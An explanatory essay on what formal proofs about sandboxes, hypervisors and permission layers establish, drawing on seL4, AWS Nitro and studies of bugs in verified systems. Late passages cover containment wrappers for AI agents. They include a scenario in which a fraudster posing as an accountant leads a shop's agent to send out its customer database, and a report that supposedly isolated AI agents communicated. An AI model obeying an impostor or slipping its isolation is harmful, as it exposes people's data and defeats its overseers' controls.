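# Verified Perimeters and the Parts of the World They Leave Out

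## What a proof about a boundary establishes

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that the behavior of software or hardware matches a precise description. Engineers write a formal model, which describes mathematically what the system does, and a second description of what it should do. They then prove that the system always does what it should, and a computer program checks each step of the proof. Unlike a test, which runs the software on inputs somebody picked, a proof covers every input within its assumptions, as Lorica (2026) explains in *Maybe we’ve been thinking about verification backwards*.

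Until recently this was practical for few projects, because a proof about a real program took experts years. Large language models have reduced the work. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the AI company's model Claude, in a project with the firm Theorem, proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the guarantee covers only inputs under 64 megabytes, at 239 specified entry points, in a formal model of one processor design running Linux.

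Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, wants people to stop talking about "formally verified software" at all because of edges like these. Keles argues that engineers verify particular properties of a thing, and that every such claim should come with a list of what it relies on. People still need to review the definitions and the formal model, though not the proof. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), writing for a company that does verification work, agree in *The proof is in the spec* that a checked proof verifies only its own formal model and specification. They add that proofs are now easy to produce, so the hard part is choosing what to model and what to assume.

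A perimeter is a sandbox, permission layer or wrapper that engineers put around software to limit what it can do. It is a good candidate for proof because its code is usually much smaller than the code it confines, and the proof can leave out how the confined code works.

Some perimeters are meant to isolate programs or systems from each other. A sandbox confines a program to its own part of a computer, and a hypervisor splits one physical computer into several virtual ones. Amazon Web Services has verified a component of its hypervisor. In their 1975 tutorial, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder defined the ideal of complete isolation as a division into compartments between which neither information nor control can flow. The best-known verified example is seL4, an operating-system kernel, the core program that allocates memory and processor time. According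 to the seL4 project, its proofs show that in suitable configurations one application cannot read or change another's data, or interfere with the other's access to resources, without authorisation.

Few useful programs can run in complete isolation, because most have to read or send something. A permission layer therefore decides whether to allow each request, and might let a program read a file but not write to it. *What we have learned applying formal methods to control AI agents* (Watson, 2026) describes turning the permission policy of OpenShell, an NVIDIA system for AI agents, into logical formulas. An agent is an AI model connected to tools that let it act.

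A wrapper sits closer still to the agent. The AI model makes a tool call, a structured request to run a function such as sending an email or issuing a refund, and the wrapper checks the call before the function runs. In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) proved a safety property of one such wrapper, a small agent framework called PocketFlow. They also recommend putting a sandbox underneath it to limit the damage from bugs at levels their proof does not cover.

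### Requirements, specifications and the world between them

The value of a proof about any of these perimeters depends on a distinction that the software engineer Michael Jackson worked out in the 1990s, partly with Pamela Zave of AT&T Bell Laboratories. In *The meaning of requirements*, Jackson (1997) was trying to explain why systems fail even when the computer runs correctly and the software meets its specification.

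Jackson separates the machine, which is the computer with its software, from the environment, which is the part of the world where people will feel the machine's effects. A requirement, R, is a condition in the environment that people want to hold: the lift comes when called, no theatre seat goes to two buyers. A specification, S, is the behaviour demanded of the machine at its interface with the environment. An environment assumption, E, is a statement about the environment that should be true whatever the machine does. The three fit together as

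E, S ⊢ R

which means that R can be deduced from E and S together, with no further knowledge of the world. Zave, in *Foundations of Requirements Engineering*, puts the moral more bluntly: where requirements are concerned, the environment is "the only thing".

A machine and its environment can affect each other only through shared phenomena, which are events and states that belong to both. When a lift controller switches on the motor, for example, that single event happens in both the computer and the lift shaft. The position of the lift car is not shared, so the controller has to rely on a sensor at each floor and on facts about the equipment. In Jackson's example, the sensor turns on when a rising car is 8.25 inches below the floor, and the car travels another 8 inches after the motor stops. A controller that cuts the motor when the sensor turns on will therefore leave the car a quarter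 of an inch below the floor, which is close enough. Some requirements are impossible for any software to meet. If a passenger presses a button and then gets out early, an ordinary lift cannot cancel the request, because none of its signals identifies the passenger.

A proof about the software can establish S but not E. Jackson insists that a programmer be able to satisfy S using only logic and the properties of the computer, with no knowledge of lifts. That is feasible because engineers have built computers so that programmers can rely on the manual. Nobody has done the same for the rest of the world, where any general statement may have exceptions that no one has listed. A prover can take "the car travels another 8 inches" as a premise, but only a measurement will reveal that a worn brake now lets the car travel another 20. The measurement can also go out of date because, as Jackson remarks,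 installing a system may itself change people's habits.

### The zoo turnstile

Jackson and Zave (1995), in *Deriving Specifications from Requirements*, applied the scheme to a turnstile at a zoo entrance. A visitor pushes the barrier halfway, and it then turns by itself and nudges the visitor in. A lock can stop the barrier from reaching the halfway position. The hardware already exists, and the job is to write the software that controls the lock.

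| Event | What happens | Shared with the machine | Controlled by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin | a valid coin goes into the slot | yes | environment |
| Push | a visitor pushes the barrier to halfway | yes | environment |
| Enter | the barrier turns fully and the visitor gets in | no | environment |
| Lock | the turnstile receives a locking signal | yes | machine |
| Unlock | the turnstile receives an unlocking signal | yes | machine |

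The zoo wants nobody to enter without paying. Coins and entries need not alternate, since a teacher may want to pay for a whole class at once, so the requirement is that at every moment

entries ≤ coins.

No programmer can implement that as it stands, because the machine gets no signal when someone enters and cannot make anyone insert a coin. So the derivation has to use facts about the environment until only things the machine can detect or control remain.

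The mechanism supplies one such fact: pushes and entries alternate, starting with a push. The number of entries therefore always equals the number of pushes or is one lower, and it is enough to guarantee that

entries ≤ pushes ≤ coins.

This is necessarily stricter than what the zoo asked for, because nothing can stop the entry that follows a push. Pushes are shared with the machine, but visitors control them. If the machine strictly alternates Unlock and Lock signals, starting with Unlock, a push is possible only between an Unlock and the next Lock. Jackson and Zave decline to guess what the turnstile does if the signals come in some other order. It might ignore them or break, so the specification requires the alternation.

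The rest of S follows from the two counts. While the lock is on and pushes equal coins, the machine must not unlock. When there is a coin in credit, it must unlock within 250 milliseconds, and it must not lock again while credit remains. When the last credit is gone, it must lock before anybody else can push. Hydraulic damping in the turnstile guarantees at least 750 milliseconds between a push and the entry, and at least 10 more before the next push, so the machine has 760 milliseconds to lock. A good controller will wait for some of that time in case another coin arrives and makes locking unnecessary.

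A companion requirement is that people who have paid can get in. No software could guarantee this literally, since a police cordon could keep them out, so Jackson and Zave require only that the machine not prevent them from entering. The facts about the barrier, the lock and the damping make up E, the rules for the lock signals make up S, and together they entail both requirements. Jackson and Zave describe their derivation as a little too informal to count as a proof, but someone could in principle make it one.

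Suppose that one morning, before anyone has paid, a visitor climbs over the barrier. The counts are zero coins, zero pushes and one entry. The machine has received no signal and sent none, and the lock has stayed on. Every rule in S holds, as a proof would have guaranteed, but R has failed because entries exceed coins. The false statement was the assumption in E that pushes and entries alternate, since this entry had no push before it.

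Jackson and Zave define Enter as pushing the barrier fully home and so gaining entry, and a climber pushes nothing. On that reading, E and the formal requirement still hold, but the requirement no longer expresses what the zoo wanted. A looser version of this mistake contributed to the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, an example Jackson discusses. A control panel indicated that a valve was shut when it was open. The indicator showed whether current was flowing in the electromagnet that worked the valve, and nobody had specified that "shut" meant the position of the valve itself.

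A broken assumption can also do more damage than the single event that breaks it. Suppose the damping wears out and a visitor who has not paid pushes 300 milliseconds after one who has. Pushes now exceed coins. The rule that requires the machine to lock applies only when the two counts are equal, because working damping would prevent pushes from ever exceeding coins. Taken literally, S no longer requires the machine to lock until later coins make the counts equal again. A controller could leave the barrier unlocked for a stream of visitors who haven't paid and still satisfy every rule. A sensible programmer would lock it anyway, but the proof does not guarantee this.

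### How far a proof can lower the risk

The entailment puts a limit on the probability of failure. If E and S both hold, R holds. So whenever R fails, at least one of E and S has failed, and the probability of "at least one" cannot exceed the sum of the separate probabilities:

P(not R) ≤ P(not E or not S) ≤ P(not E) + P(not S).

Nothing here requires the two kinds of failure to be independent.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that over a year the environment assumptions (E) fail with probability 5% and the software violates its specification with probability 1%. The probability that the requirement fails is then at most 6%. If verification reduces the software's 1% to one in a million, the bound falls only to 5.0001%, so a ten-thousandfold improvement in the software lowers the bound by about one percentage point. The same proof is worth much more if E fails with a probability of only 0.1%,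 because it then lowers the bound from 1.1% to about 0.1%, a reduction of roughly 90%. The value of a proof about a perimeter therefore depends heavily on the probability that the environment assumptions fail, which the proof does not address.

This is an upper bound, and the true risk may be well below it, since R can hold by luck when E has failed. For example, a visitor might insert a coin and then climb over anyway. The assumption about pushes is then false, but entries still do not exceed coins, at least until someone else uses the leftover credit. The bound limits what the zoo can claim on the strength of the proof.

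Jackson makes a similar point without numbers. Any match between the informal world and a formal description of it carries some error, and the claim that a system will meet its requirements cannot be more accurate than that match. Realistic figures are also hard to obtain, particularly against an attacker. Saltzer and Schroeder observed that some protection mechanisms may be logically impossible to defeat by systematic attack. An intruder then has to wait for a hardware fault or search for a mistake in the implementation, and it is very difficult to estimate reliably how long that will take.

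### The trusted base and complete mediation

Verification does not bring P(not S) to zero either, because the proof is about a formal model and the machine is a physical object running real code. In security engineering, the trusted computing base is the part of a system that must work correctly for its security goals to hold. According to the course notes of CS 161, a computer security course at Berkeley, anything outside that base can misbehave, even maliciously, without defeating those goals. For a verified perimeter, the trusted base is everything that must be right for the proved result to hold in practice, including the tools, the hardware and any code the proof leaves out.

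seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* is an unusually frank list of the project's assumptions. The proofs assume the correctness of about 340 lines of hand-written assembly code in the version for ARM processors, and some 1,200 lines of code that start the kernel. They also assume that the hardware works as the formal model predicts, including the caches that hold copies of memory close to the processor. One part of the argument, about how the kernel reaches its own memory, is not derived from first principles, and readers "have to trust us that we got all necessary conditions". The proof that secrets do not leak covers only the channels in the formal model, which excludes timing, a typical side channel (a way for information to pass that nobody designed for the purpose). The project also assumes that the proof checker works correctly, but leaves this off the list because it considers it a different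 kind of assumption, and one much less likely to cause trouble. The compiler is no longer on the list for some processors, because a further automatic proof compares the compiled code with its source.

However, seL4 reports that no one has found a functional correctness defect in the roughly 10,000 lines of verified code since the proof was finished in 2009. The one-in-a-million figure may have been invented, but this record suggests that a very small number is not absurd for the proved part itself.

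A short list is worth a lot of effort, for the same reason Saltzer and Schroeder gave for keeping protection mechanisms small and simple. Normal users do not try improper ways in, so normal use does not reveal a mistake that opens one. People have to find it by reading the code line by line, which they can only do if there is not much code.

The other condition every perimeter depends on is the one the climber broke, which Saltzer and Schroeder called complete mediation. Their rule for designers was "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." For a perimeter in general, this means that every effect of the confined system must pass through the checked interface. A proof that the check is correct doesn't cover effects that never reach it. Saltzer and Schroeder applied the rule to startup, crash recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as ordinary running. The system also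 needs a foolproof way to identify the source of each request. If it stores earlier decisions to save time, it has to update them when someone's permissions change.

In Jackson's terms, complete mediation is largely an environment assumption, because it concerns what exists besides the checked code. Jackson notes that a kernel's environment includes the rest of the same computer. For seL4, that includes devices with direct memory access, such as some network cards, which can write to memory without going through the processor. A faulty or hostile device could overwrite the kernel without any of the kernel's checks running. The seL4 proofs assume that such devices are absent or behave properly, so the project says that their drivers need separate verification. Moon and Varshney's corresponding assumption, which they call "effect exclusivity", is that every externally visible effect available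 to the agent goes through their wrapper's interface and has an event to represent it in the formal model. Their proof takes this as given. Whether it holds for a particular installation depends on what else the agent's process can reach, such as a network connection or a bug in the underlying language runtime.

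## What Amazon Web Services has proved about its boundaries

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, rents out virtual machines. One physical server may hold machines belonging to several customers, any of whom might run hostile software. A hypervisor keeps the virtual machines apart, and since 2017 AWS has used its own, the Nitro Hypervisor. According to Amazon Science's *EC2’s formally verified “isolation engine” provides mathematical assurance of virtual-machine isolation*, the Nitro Hypervisor also handles business logic, device drivers and features specific to AWS, and its designers did not have verification in mind.

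AWS therefore moved the part that enforces isolation into a new, much smaller program, the Nitro Isolation Engine. The rest of the hypervisor still decides which virtual machines to create, what resources each one gets and when each one runs, but it now has to send the engine a request for any operation that touches the state of a guest (a customer's virtual machine). The engine checks each request before acting on it. The computer scientist John Rushby coined the term "separation kernel" in 1981 for a minimal component like this, which enforces isolation but makes no decisions about what to isolate.

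AWS announced the Nitro Isolation Engine in December 2025 and released it in 2026 on all virtual machines running on its own Graviton5 processor. In *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*, Saidi calls Nitro the first formally verified cloud hypervisor. More exactly, AWS has verified much of one component of the hypervisor and designed the system so that mistakes in the other components cannot expose a customer's data.

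### Two guests, one memory

The engine isolates guests mainly by controlling the Stage Two translation tables (Mulligan, 2025, *Nitro Isolation Engine*). Inside a guest, the operating system sets up a first translation, from each program's addresses to addresses that it treats as physical. The processor then translates those into real memory addresses, using a Stage Two table that the guest cannot change. If two guests both write to what each calls page 5, one guest's table might direct the write to page 812 of real memory and the other's to page 3,047. As long as the first guest's table contains none of the second guest's private pages, any address the first guest tries will lead only to its own pages or an error.

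Anyone who can change the tables can break the isolation, so the engine has to get every change right. If the hypervisor requests that page 3,047 go into the first guest's table while the second guest still keeps private data there, the engine must reject the request. When the page becomes free, the engine must erase it before another guest can use it. Saidi adds that the engine controls access to the guests' processor registers and to input and output devices, and that no other component mediates access to customer data. AWS rebuilt its hypervisor to get this complete mediation. The boundary separates the guests from the hypervisor as well as from each other, so an attacker who took over the hypervisor would still have to get past the engine.

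### From code to theorem

AWS wrote the engine in Rust, a programming language designed to prevent common memory errors, and used only a restricted part of it called μRust. Its engineers defined the meaning of μRust in the logic of Isabelle/HOL, the proof assistant that the seL4 project also used. They then gave the engine's functions contracts, each with a precondition about the state of the system before the function runs and a postcondition about the state afterwards. The engineers have to prove that whenever the precondition holds, the function finishes and the postcondition then holds. A crash or an endless loop would break the contract, so the proof rules those out too, along with memory errors such as writing past the end of a buffer.

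Amazon Science gives the example of a virtual processor requesting that the engine turn it on. Since the processor must already be on to make the request, the contract requires the engine to return an error code, AlreadyOn, and to leave everything else in the system unchanged. The second requirement is the important one for security, because a contract that specified only the error code would permit an engine that returned the right code but also exposed a page of someone's memory. AWS writes its contracts in separation logic, which lets engineers describe the memory a function uses and conclude that the rest is unchanged.

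To prove a contract, the engineers work backwards from its postcondition. For each operation, they calculate the weakest precondition, the least that must be true beforehand for the operation to end acceptably. For x + y, the sum must not overflow the space available for it. When they reach the start of the function, they show that the contract's precondition implies the condition they have calculated.

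Mulligan put the result at around 260,000 lines of Isabelle in December 2025, and it had grown to 330,000 by the engine's release. Amazon Science's *Isabelle/HOL* explains that a large share of the lines specify the Graviton5 architecture, the engine's operations and the security properties. According to Amazon Science, Isabelle could check a version of about 250,000 lines in half an hour on an ordinary laptop, but a person would need far longer to check whether the specifications describe the right things.

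AWS groups what it has proved into three results. Functional correctness means that the engine's code fulfils its contracts. Integrity means that operations on one virtual machine do not affect the private state of another. Confidentiality is harder to define, and AWS states it as noninterference. For the security proofs, the engineers also wrote a simpler description of the engine, in which each request is a single indivisible step, and linked it to the detailed contracts with another proof.

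### Noninterference

It would not be enough to prove that no guest can read another's memory, because a secret can leak without anyone reading it directly. Noninterference instead concerns what an observer could work out. Write s ≈ t to mean that the observer cannot tell state s from state t. The engine satisfies noninterference if, for every pair of states and every step it can take,

s ≈ t implies step(s) ≈ step(t).

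Amazon Science illustrates this with two simple machines, A and B, each with a public register that the observer can see and a private one that the observer cannot. For example, suppose both machines run a program that sets the public register to 1 if the private register holds 1, and otherwise does nothing.

| Machine | Private register | Public register before | Public register after |
|---|---|---|---|
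| A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The observer cannot tell the machines apart before the program runs but can afterwards, so the program violates noninterference. The program changed nothing on machine A, but an observer who knows the program can infer from the lack of change that the private register does not hold 1. Examining a single run on A would not reveal this leak, which is why the definition compares two possible states. A program that always adds 1 to the public register would pass. If every step passes, two states that look alike at the start still look alike after any number of steps, so the observer never learns which secret the machine holds.

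Taken strictly, this would forbid disclosures that a cloud service needs. A guest that turns on a second virtual processor presumably has to reveal this to the hypervisor, which does the scheduling. AWS's theorem therefore allows for permitted flows of information out of a guest. One way to write such an allowance is to let D(s) stand for the information that the guest may disclose in state s, and to require only that

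s ≈ t and D(s) = D(t) together imply step(s) ≈ step(t).

If the rules allow disclosing whether the private register holds 1, then A and B differ in D, and the program above is acceptable. The observer still cannot use the program to tell a private 7 from a private 8.

The theorem's value depends on D, the list of permitted disclosures. If D included the guest's entire memory, the condition would hold even for an engine that published everything, so a reviewer needs to read D as carefully as the theorem. The definition of the observer matters too. Chong, Dockins and colleagues (2026), in *Nitro Isolation Engine: Formally Verifying a Production Hypervisor*, describe theirs as "expansive", which makes the result stronger because it is harder to keep secrets from an observer who can see more. But if the observer in the formal model can't measure time, the theorem excludes timing side channels,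 as seL4's does.

AWS also defends against side channels through the design of its servers. AWS's *The EC2 approach to preventing side-channels* describes a policy of limiting how far customers share critical system resources, even where nobody yet knows a practical way to exploit the sharing.

### Where the proof stops

Mulligan says the functional results hold "providing our modelling assumptions are accurate". Saidi names two of the assumptions, that the Rust compiler and the hardware are correct, and refers readers to an AWS white paper for the others. The theorems are about AWS's mathematical descriptions of μRust and the Graviton5 architecture, which the compiled code and the chip might not match. AWS has tried to reduce this risk by generating runnable code from its specifications and using it to test conformance.

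Several processor cores may also need the engine at once. The team used two other verification tools, Iris and Verus, to prove correct the locks and barriers that coordinate the cores. This leaves reviewers to check whether the results from all three tools fit together as intended.

The proof also leaves out parts of the engine. Mulligan's announcement described functional correctness "for all operations", but Chong and colleagues give a narrower list: the core requests for managing virtual machines, power management for guests, various utility requests, and part of the handling of aborts, which occur when the processor cannot complete a memory access or an instruction. The team has not yet covered the management of PCI devices, such as network and storage hardware, or the virtual interrupt controller, which signals to a guest that something needs its attention.

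The proofs do not yet cover the device code. This is a significant gap, because devices with direct memory access are as dangerous here as they are to seL4. AWS's engine is supposed to control access to devices, but AWS has not yet proved that it does so correctly. Saidi says AWS will extend the proofs to all the major components of the engine that affect security.

Outsiders cannot yet check much of this. AWS has published AutoCorrode, the general-purpose library behind the proofs, and plans to let third parties inspect the isolation engine's source code and proofs. AWS also makes the broader claim that its own staff cannot access customers' data, but most of the evidence for that is not formal proof. Wilson (2026), in *Overview of the AWS Nitro System*, cites the servers' lack of remote login, a commitment in AWS's terms of service, and a 2023 review by the security firm NCC Group, done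 before the isolation engine existed.

### A billion permission checks a second

The isolation engine keeps customers apart, and AWS's separate authorization engine decides who can do what with a customer's data and resources. It handles more than a billion requests a second for over 200 services. Customers write policies made up of statements, each allowing or denying a user an action on a resource. In *Formally Verified Cloud-Scale Authorization*, Chakarov, Geldenhuys and colleagues give the example of a user named Eve who may read and write JPEG files in the "eve" folder if their names start with "photo-". The engine grants a request if at least one matching statement allows it and none denies it. Otherwise it refuses.

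The rule is short, but the Java program that applied it had been in use for about a decade, and customers depended on its exact behaviour. AWS wanted to improve the program without changing its answers. Over four years, it built a replacement in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. The team first wrote a readable specification that could run, though slowly. They then wrote a fast implementation and proved that it always gives the same answer as the specification. When matching patterns like "photo-*.jpg", the specification's running time can grow exponentially with the length of the text, while the implementation's grows only with the square of the length. The team also proved 52 statements about the specification, including that an explicit denial overrides any permission.

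The implementation has 2,751 lines, and the specification and proofs have 11,570. Another 1,557 lines describe the Java libraries that the engine uses, and the proofs rely on these descriptions being correct. The trusted base also includes a compiler that the team wrote to turn Dafny into readable Java. Random testing found several bugs in the compiler, and the team fixed them.

None of this could show that the specification matched the old engine, so the team compared the two directly. Early tests on generated policies and requests found 13 differences. Then, throughout 2023, the team ran the new engine as a "shadow" of the old one. It received the same live requests, but its answers were used only to raise an alert when they differed from the old engine's. The team started with 0.1% of samples and gradually increased this to 100%.

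Shadow testing exposed seven more mismatches, all caused by errors or omissions in the specification, not by the proofs or tools. In one case, the team had dropped milliseconds from dates and times to simplify the proofs. They reasoned that policy changes can take seconds to spread through the cloud anyway, but the old engine kept the milliseconds, so the two engines occasionally gave different answers. The proof was still valid because the new engine's code matched its specification, which was wrong about milliseconds.

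The eighth version agreed with the old engine on 10<sup>15</sup> live samples, but even a test this large can miss rare mismatches. If a fraction p of requests produced a mismatch, the chance of seeing none in n independent samples would be about e<sup>−np</sup>. For 10<sup>15</sup> samples, this chance is still 5% when p is 3 × 10<sup>−15</sup>, a rate that would mean a mismatch about every four days at a billion requests a second. Attackers also choose their requests, so ordinary traffic is not a random sample of theirs. The proof fills part of this gap because it covers every input, including ones no customer has ever sent. After the launch in early 2024, AWS kept the old engine running as the shadow for another month and found no differences.

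Few projects can check a specification this thoroughly, because few have an old system whose answers count as right by definition. The method preserves any mistakes the old engine made. Cedar, a newer AWS policy language, had no predecessor to match. Its developers have proved the key properties of its specification, and they test handwritten Rust code against that specification.

### Why these proofs need few assumptions about the world

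The isolation requirement is that no customer's virtual machine can read or alter another's private data on the same server. That data sits in memory and registers that the isolation engine controls, so AWS's specification is almost the same as the requirement. In Jackson and Zave's zoo example, by contrast, the machine could not detect a visitor's entry, so they needed facts about barriers and damping to connect the entry to the lock. The AWS proof also needs no assumption about how customers behave, because it applies to any program a guest might run. In authorization, similarly, the engine can work out its answer entirely from the policies and the details of the request.

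Both components also have few functions. The authorization engine has essentially one, with three possible answers. The isolation engine has more, but few enough for engineers to write a detailed contract for each.

The assumptions that remain are mostly about equipment AWS designs or chooses. AWS's *The components of the Nitro System* explains that networking and storage run on Nitro Cards, self-contained computers physically separate from the main board where customers' software runs. According to Wilson, a dedicated security chip protects the server against unauthorised changes to its firmware. Unlike Jackson's programmer, who had to accept the lift's brakes as they were, AWS can redesign a part that makes the proof difficult, as it did when it took privileges away from the hypervisor. In the bound P(not R) ≤ P(not E) + P(not S), AWS reduces P(not S) by proof and P(not E) by ordinary engineering.

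AWS itself builds the equipment, writes the formal model of it and reports the results, so a mistaken belief about the chip could go into both the design and the proof without anyone noticing. Outside inspection of the definitions would therefore be particularly useful.

### What is left to the customer

AWS describes security as a responsibility it shares with its customers. AWS is responsible for security of the cloud, meaning the infrastructure, and customers are responsible for security in the cloud. According to AWS's documentation for Nitro Enclaves, a product for processing sensitive data, the customer's share depends on the service. Customers must also consider the sensitivity of their data, their company's requirements and the law.

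Suppose an administrator intends to give Eve access to one folder but writes a policy that covers every folder. The authorization engine will correctly let her open other people's files. Mistakes like this are easier to make when several policies apply at once. *Modeling the AWS Authorization Engine* (Barnett, D'Antoni and colleagues, 2025) presents a formal model of how the different types of policy interact and a tool for analysing them. Such a tool can help an administrator find out what a set of policies allows, but the administrator still has to know who should have access to what.

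Customers who want further boundaries inside their own systems also have work to do. Enclaves are isolated compartments within a customer's virtual machine, and *A few notes on AWS Nitro Enclaves* (2024), from the security firm Trail of Bits, warns that an attacker can target an enclave from the machine that contains it. It also advises developers on the communication channel between the two, randomness, timekeeping and side channels. A newer product, Nitro Sandboxes, can run each workload in its own small virtual machine, but only if the customer has opted that workload in, as InfoQ's *AWS Nitro Sandboxes Put Each EKS Pod in its Own MicroVM* (2026) reports. These small virtual machines use AWS's Firecracker software, which the proof about the isolation engine does not cover.

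Even if AWS and its customer both do their parts correctly, the customer can still be harmed. Imagine that a shop and a bank rent virtual machines on the same Graviton5 server. The shop runs an AI agent that can read its customer database and send messages over the internet. A fraudster writes to the agent, posing as the shop's accountant, and the agent sends the fraudster the whole database.

Every check passes. The agent's program uses only memory that belongs to the shop's virtual machine. The authorization engine allows the request because the shop gave the agent permission to read the database. The data leaves through the shop's own network connection, which the shop is entitled to use. The shop's customers lose their privacy, even though the bank's private data stays unread and unaltered, as the isolation theorem guarantees.

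The bank gets this protection whatever the shop runs, because the proof does not depend on what the shop's software does or what its data means. For the same reason, the proof offers no way to tell a stolen database from an order confirmation. The bank's protection covers only its virtual machine's private state. If the fraudster took control of the shop's machine, the isolation engine would not stop them from using it to attack the bank's public website over the internet, as they could from any other computer.

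In December 2026 AWS also announced Greenlight, a service that mathematically proves that agents keep within bounds, according to Amazon's *2026 AWS re:Invent News Brief* (2026). Such a proof would help the shop only if somebody had thought to set a bound against sending the database to the fraudster.

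## Failures found outside the proved part of verified systems

AWS can redesign its own equipment to suit a proof, but most people who verify software have to run it on operating systems, networks and libraries that other people wrote. Their proofs hold only if they have understood those components correctly. To test how well developers had done this, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) spent more than eight months looking for bugs in three verified systems for *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*.

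### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

A distributed system runs on several computers that have to stay in agreement even when one of them crashes or a message is lost. They follow a protocol, a set of rules for exchanging messages, which is notoriously hard to implement. IronFleet and Verdi aimed to prove that a group of servers would behave like a single reliable one. Chapar aimed to prove a weaker guarantee, that nobody would see the effect of an event while its cause was still hidden. All three were research prototypes, with between 20,000 and 54,000 lines of code each.

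Fonseca and colleagues looked through the code and documentation for assumptions that might be false, then tested them. They used a fuzzer, a program that exposes software to random or damaged input, to duplicate network packets and make disk operations fail. They also checked each system for bugs known from the others or from unverified systems, and found 16 bugs in all.

| Location | Bugs | Systems affected | Effect |
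|---|---|---|---|
| Unproved code connecting the protocol to the network and disk | 11 | Verdi (8), Chapar (3) | 9 made servers crash or hang |
| Verification tools | 3 | IronFleet | 2 could report success for an incorrect program; 1 stopped the prover from running |
| Specifications | 2 | IronFleet, Chapar | an incorrect program could pass |
| The proved protocols | 0 | none | none |

One of the simplest failures was in how Verdi received requests. Its clients sent them over TCP, the internet's usual method for delivering a stream of bytes in order. TCP does not mark where one message ends and the next begins, so a program that reads from the stream gets whatever has arrived so far. If a client sends the 16 bytes "PUT colour green" and the network delivers 10 of them first, the server's first read returns "PUT colour". Verdi's connecting code treated each read as a whole request, so it tried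 to decode the fragment, failed and crashed the server. The proof remained correct, since it describes what the protocol does with a complete request. The fix is to store the incoming bytes until the whole request has arrived.

Another bug let a client hide a second command inside the name of an item it was requesting, and the server would carry out both. Verdi separated commands with spaces and line breaks but did not distinguish these from spaces and line breaks in the client's own data. A crash could also lose data, because every 1,000 events Verdi saved a new snapshot of its data but erased the old one before the new one was safely on disk.

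The verification tools also had bugs. IronFleet's developers had packaged a 64-bit theorem prover with 32-bit libraries, so the prover crashed on startup. The program that ran the prover read only the first message in the output, which listed zero errors, and missed the next one, which reported the crash. It then reported that the code had passed, and would have done the same for any program, including one that asserted something false.

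The specification bug in IronFleet is more debatable. A network can deliver the same request twice, and IronFleet's servers contained code to carry it out only once, but the specification did not require this. Fonseca and colleagues disabled that code by changing seven lines, and the altered program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about the omission and that their definition of correctness did not include carrying out each request only once. They added a comment to the source code saying so.

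### What the zero is worth

The absence of protocol bugs in the verified systems is good evidence for verification. When Fonseca and colleagues sampled 555 bug reports from one year for four unverified systems in practical use, 12 concerned the protocol, and each system had at least one. They attribute the difference to redundancy. A proved component can violate its proved property only if a programmer makes a mistake in the code and the specification or the verifier contains a second mistake that hides it.

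But the 12 protocol bugs are only about 2% of the 555. Data storage on single machines accounted for 230 and management tools for 160. A perfect proof of the protocol would have left nearly all the reported bugs in place, although protocol bugs can be among the most damaging.

Fonseca and colleagues conclude that the dangerous part of the trusted base is small, often a few hundred lines where proved and unproved components meet. That conclusion partly reflects the scope of their study, which excluded bugs in the operating system, the core of the verifier and the hardware. The proportions are rough because the study covered only three systems and 16 bugs. But IronFleet had the fewest unverified components of the three, and the team found no bugs in its connecting code.

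The researchers built a test kit, called PK, to check the assumptions behind the proofs. It runs the connecting code without the verified code and checks three properties that the proofs rely on: messages between servers arrive intact, messages between clients and servers arrive intact, and the stored log survives a crash. Its fuzzer reorders and duplicates packets, interrupts disk writes and simulates operating system errors. To test specifications, PK disables random parts of the program and checks whether the result still passes verification, which would suggest that the specification is too weak. It also tests the verifier with proofs that should fail.

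PK detects 13 of the 16 bugs. It misses a test in Chapar that could never fail, a tool that reported success when a user interrupted it, and a crash in Verdi when a server ran out of stack memory, which a program uses to keep track of unfinished function calls.

### False assumptions and missing interfaces

The stack crash happened when a server came back after missing more than 500,000 requests. To find the missing entries, the leading server used a function that called itself for each one, and each unfinished call took up more of the stack until it overflowed and the leader crashed. The recovering server could then crash the next leader in the same way, and so bring down the whole system. The function came from verified code, and its proof was correct.

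Both this bug and the partial read crashed a server, but they are different kinds of mistake. Verdi's developers had modelled client requests but assumed something false about how they arrive, and anybody who wrote that assumption down could test it. The formal model omitted the stack, so there was no statement about it to test. In Jackson's terms, a false assumption is a false statement in E, while a missing interface is an omission from E. A reviewer can check every assumption on a list without thinking of the stack. Fonseca and colleagues suggest monitoring the resources that verified components use, which might at least reveal that something unexpected is happening.

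Both kinds of mistake still occur in software based on Raft, the protocol that Verdi's developers proved correct. Hundreds of groups have implemented Raft from its published description, and it also has a formal specification. In 2026, Lim and colleagues at the testing company Antithesis reported bugs in every Raft implementation they had tested, including a popular one from HashiCorp.

Raft's description assumes that a server handles one message at a time. To save time, HashiCorp's version handled "heartbeats", the short messages that show a leader is still active, separately from everything else. A heartbeat can also tell a server that a new leader has taken over. If one arrived while the old leader was recording a command, the old leader could label that command as belonging to the new leader's term. Servers then stored different commands at the same position with the same label, so nothing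 revealed the conflict. In one test, three servers agreed on 243 commands and disagreed on the 244th.

Another HashiCorp bug could make a server install snapshots in an endless loop. Raft's formal specification doesn't cover snapshot installation. The Raft paper does give a rule for this case, but the code didn't follow it.

Omissions are particularly dangerous for claims of isolation, because such claims cover every channel. In August 2026, METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, reported that supposedly isolated AI agents had communicated with each other.

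### What seL4 takes for granted

The seL4 project deals with this problem by publishing its assumptions. Some are about code that its engineers have reviewed by hand but not proved, including about 340 lines of assembly that handle entry to and exit from the kernel and operate the hardware directly. This code must also keep the processor's caches consistent and manage its stored address translations. The proofs assume that these two tasks never change how the kernel behaves, which is true only if the code does them correctly.

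The current proofs also leave out the code that starts the kernel. Such code can be verified, since the project proved an earlier version of it correct against a precise, executable specification.

The assumption about hardware is broader. It requires that nobody has tampered with the machine and that it runs within its operating conditions. If a cosmic ray flips a bit in memory, the theorem no longer applies to that machine. Conventional testing doesn't help against cosmic rays either, as seL4 points out.

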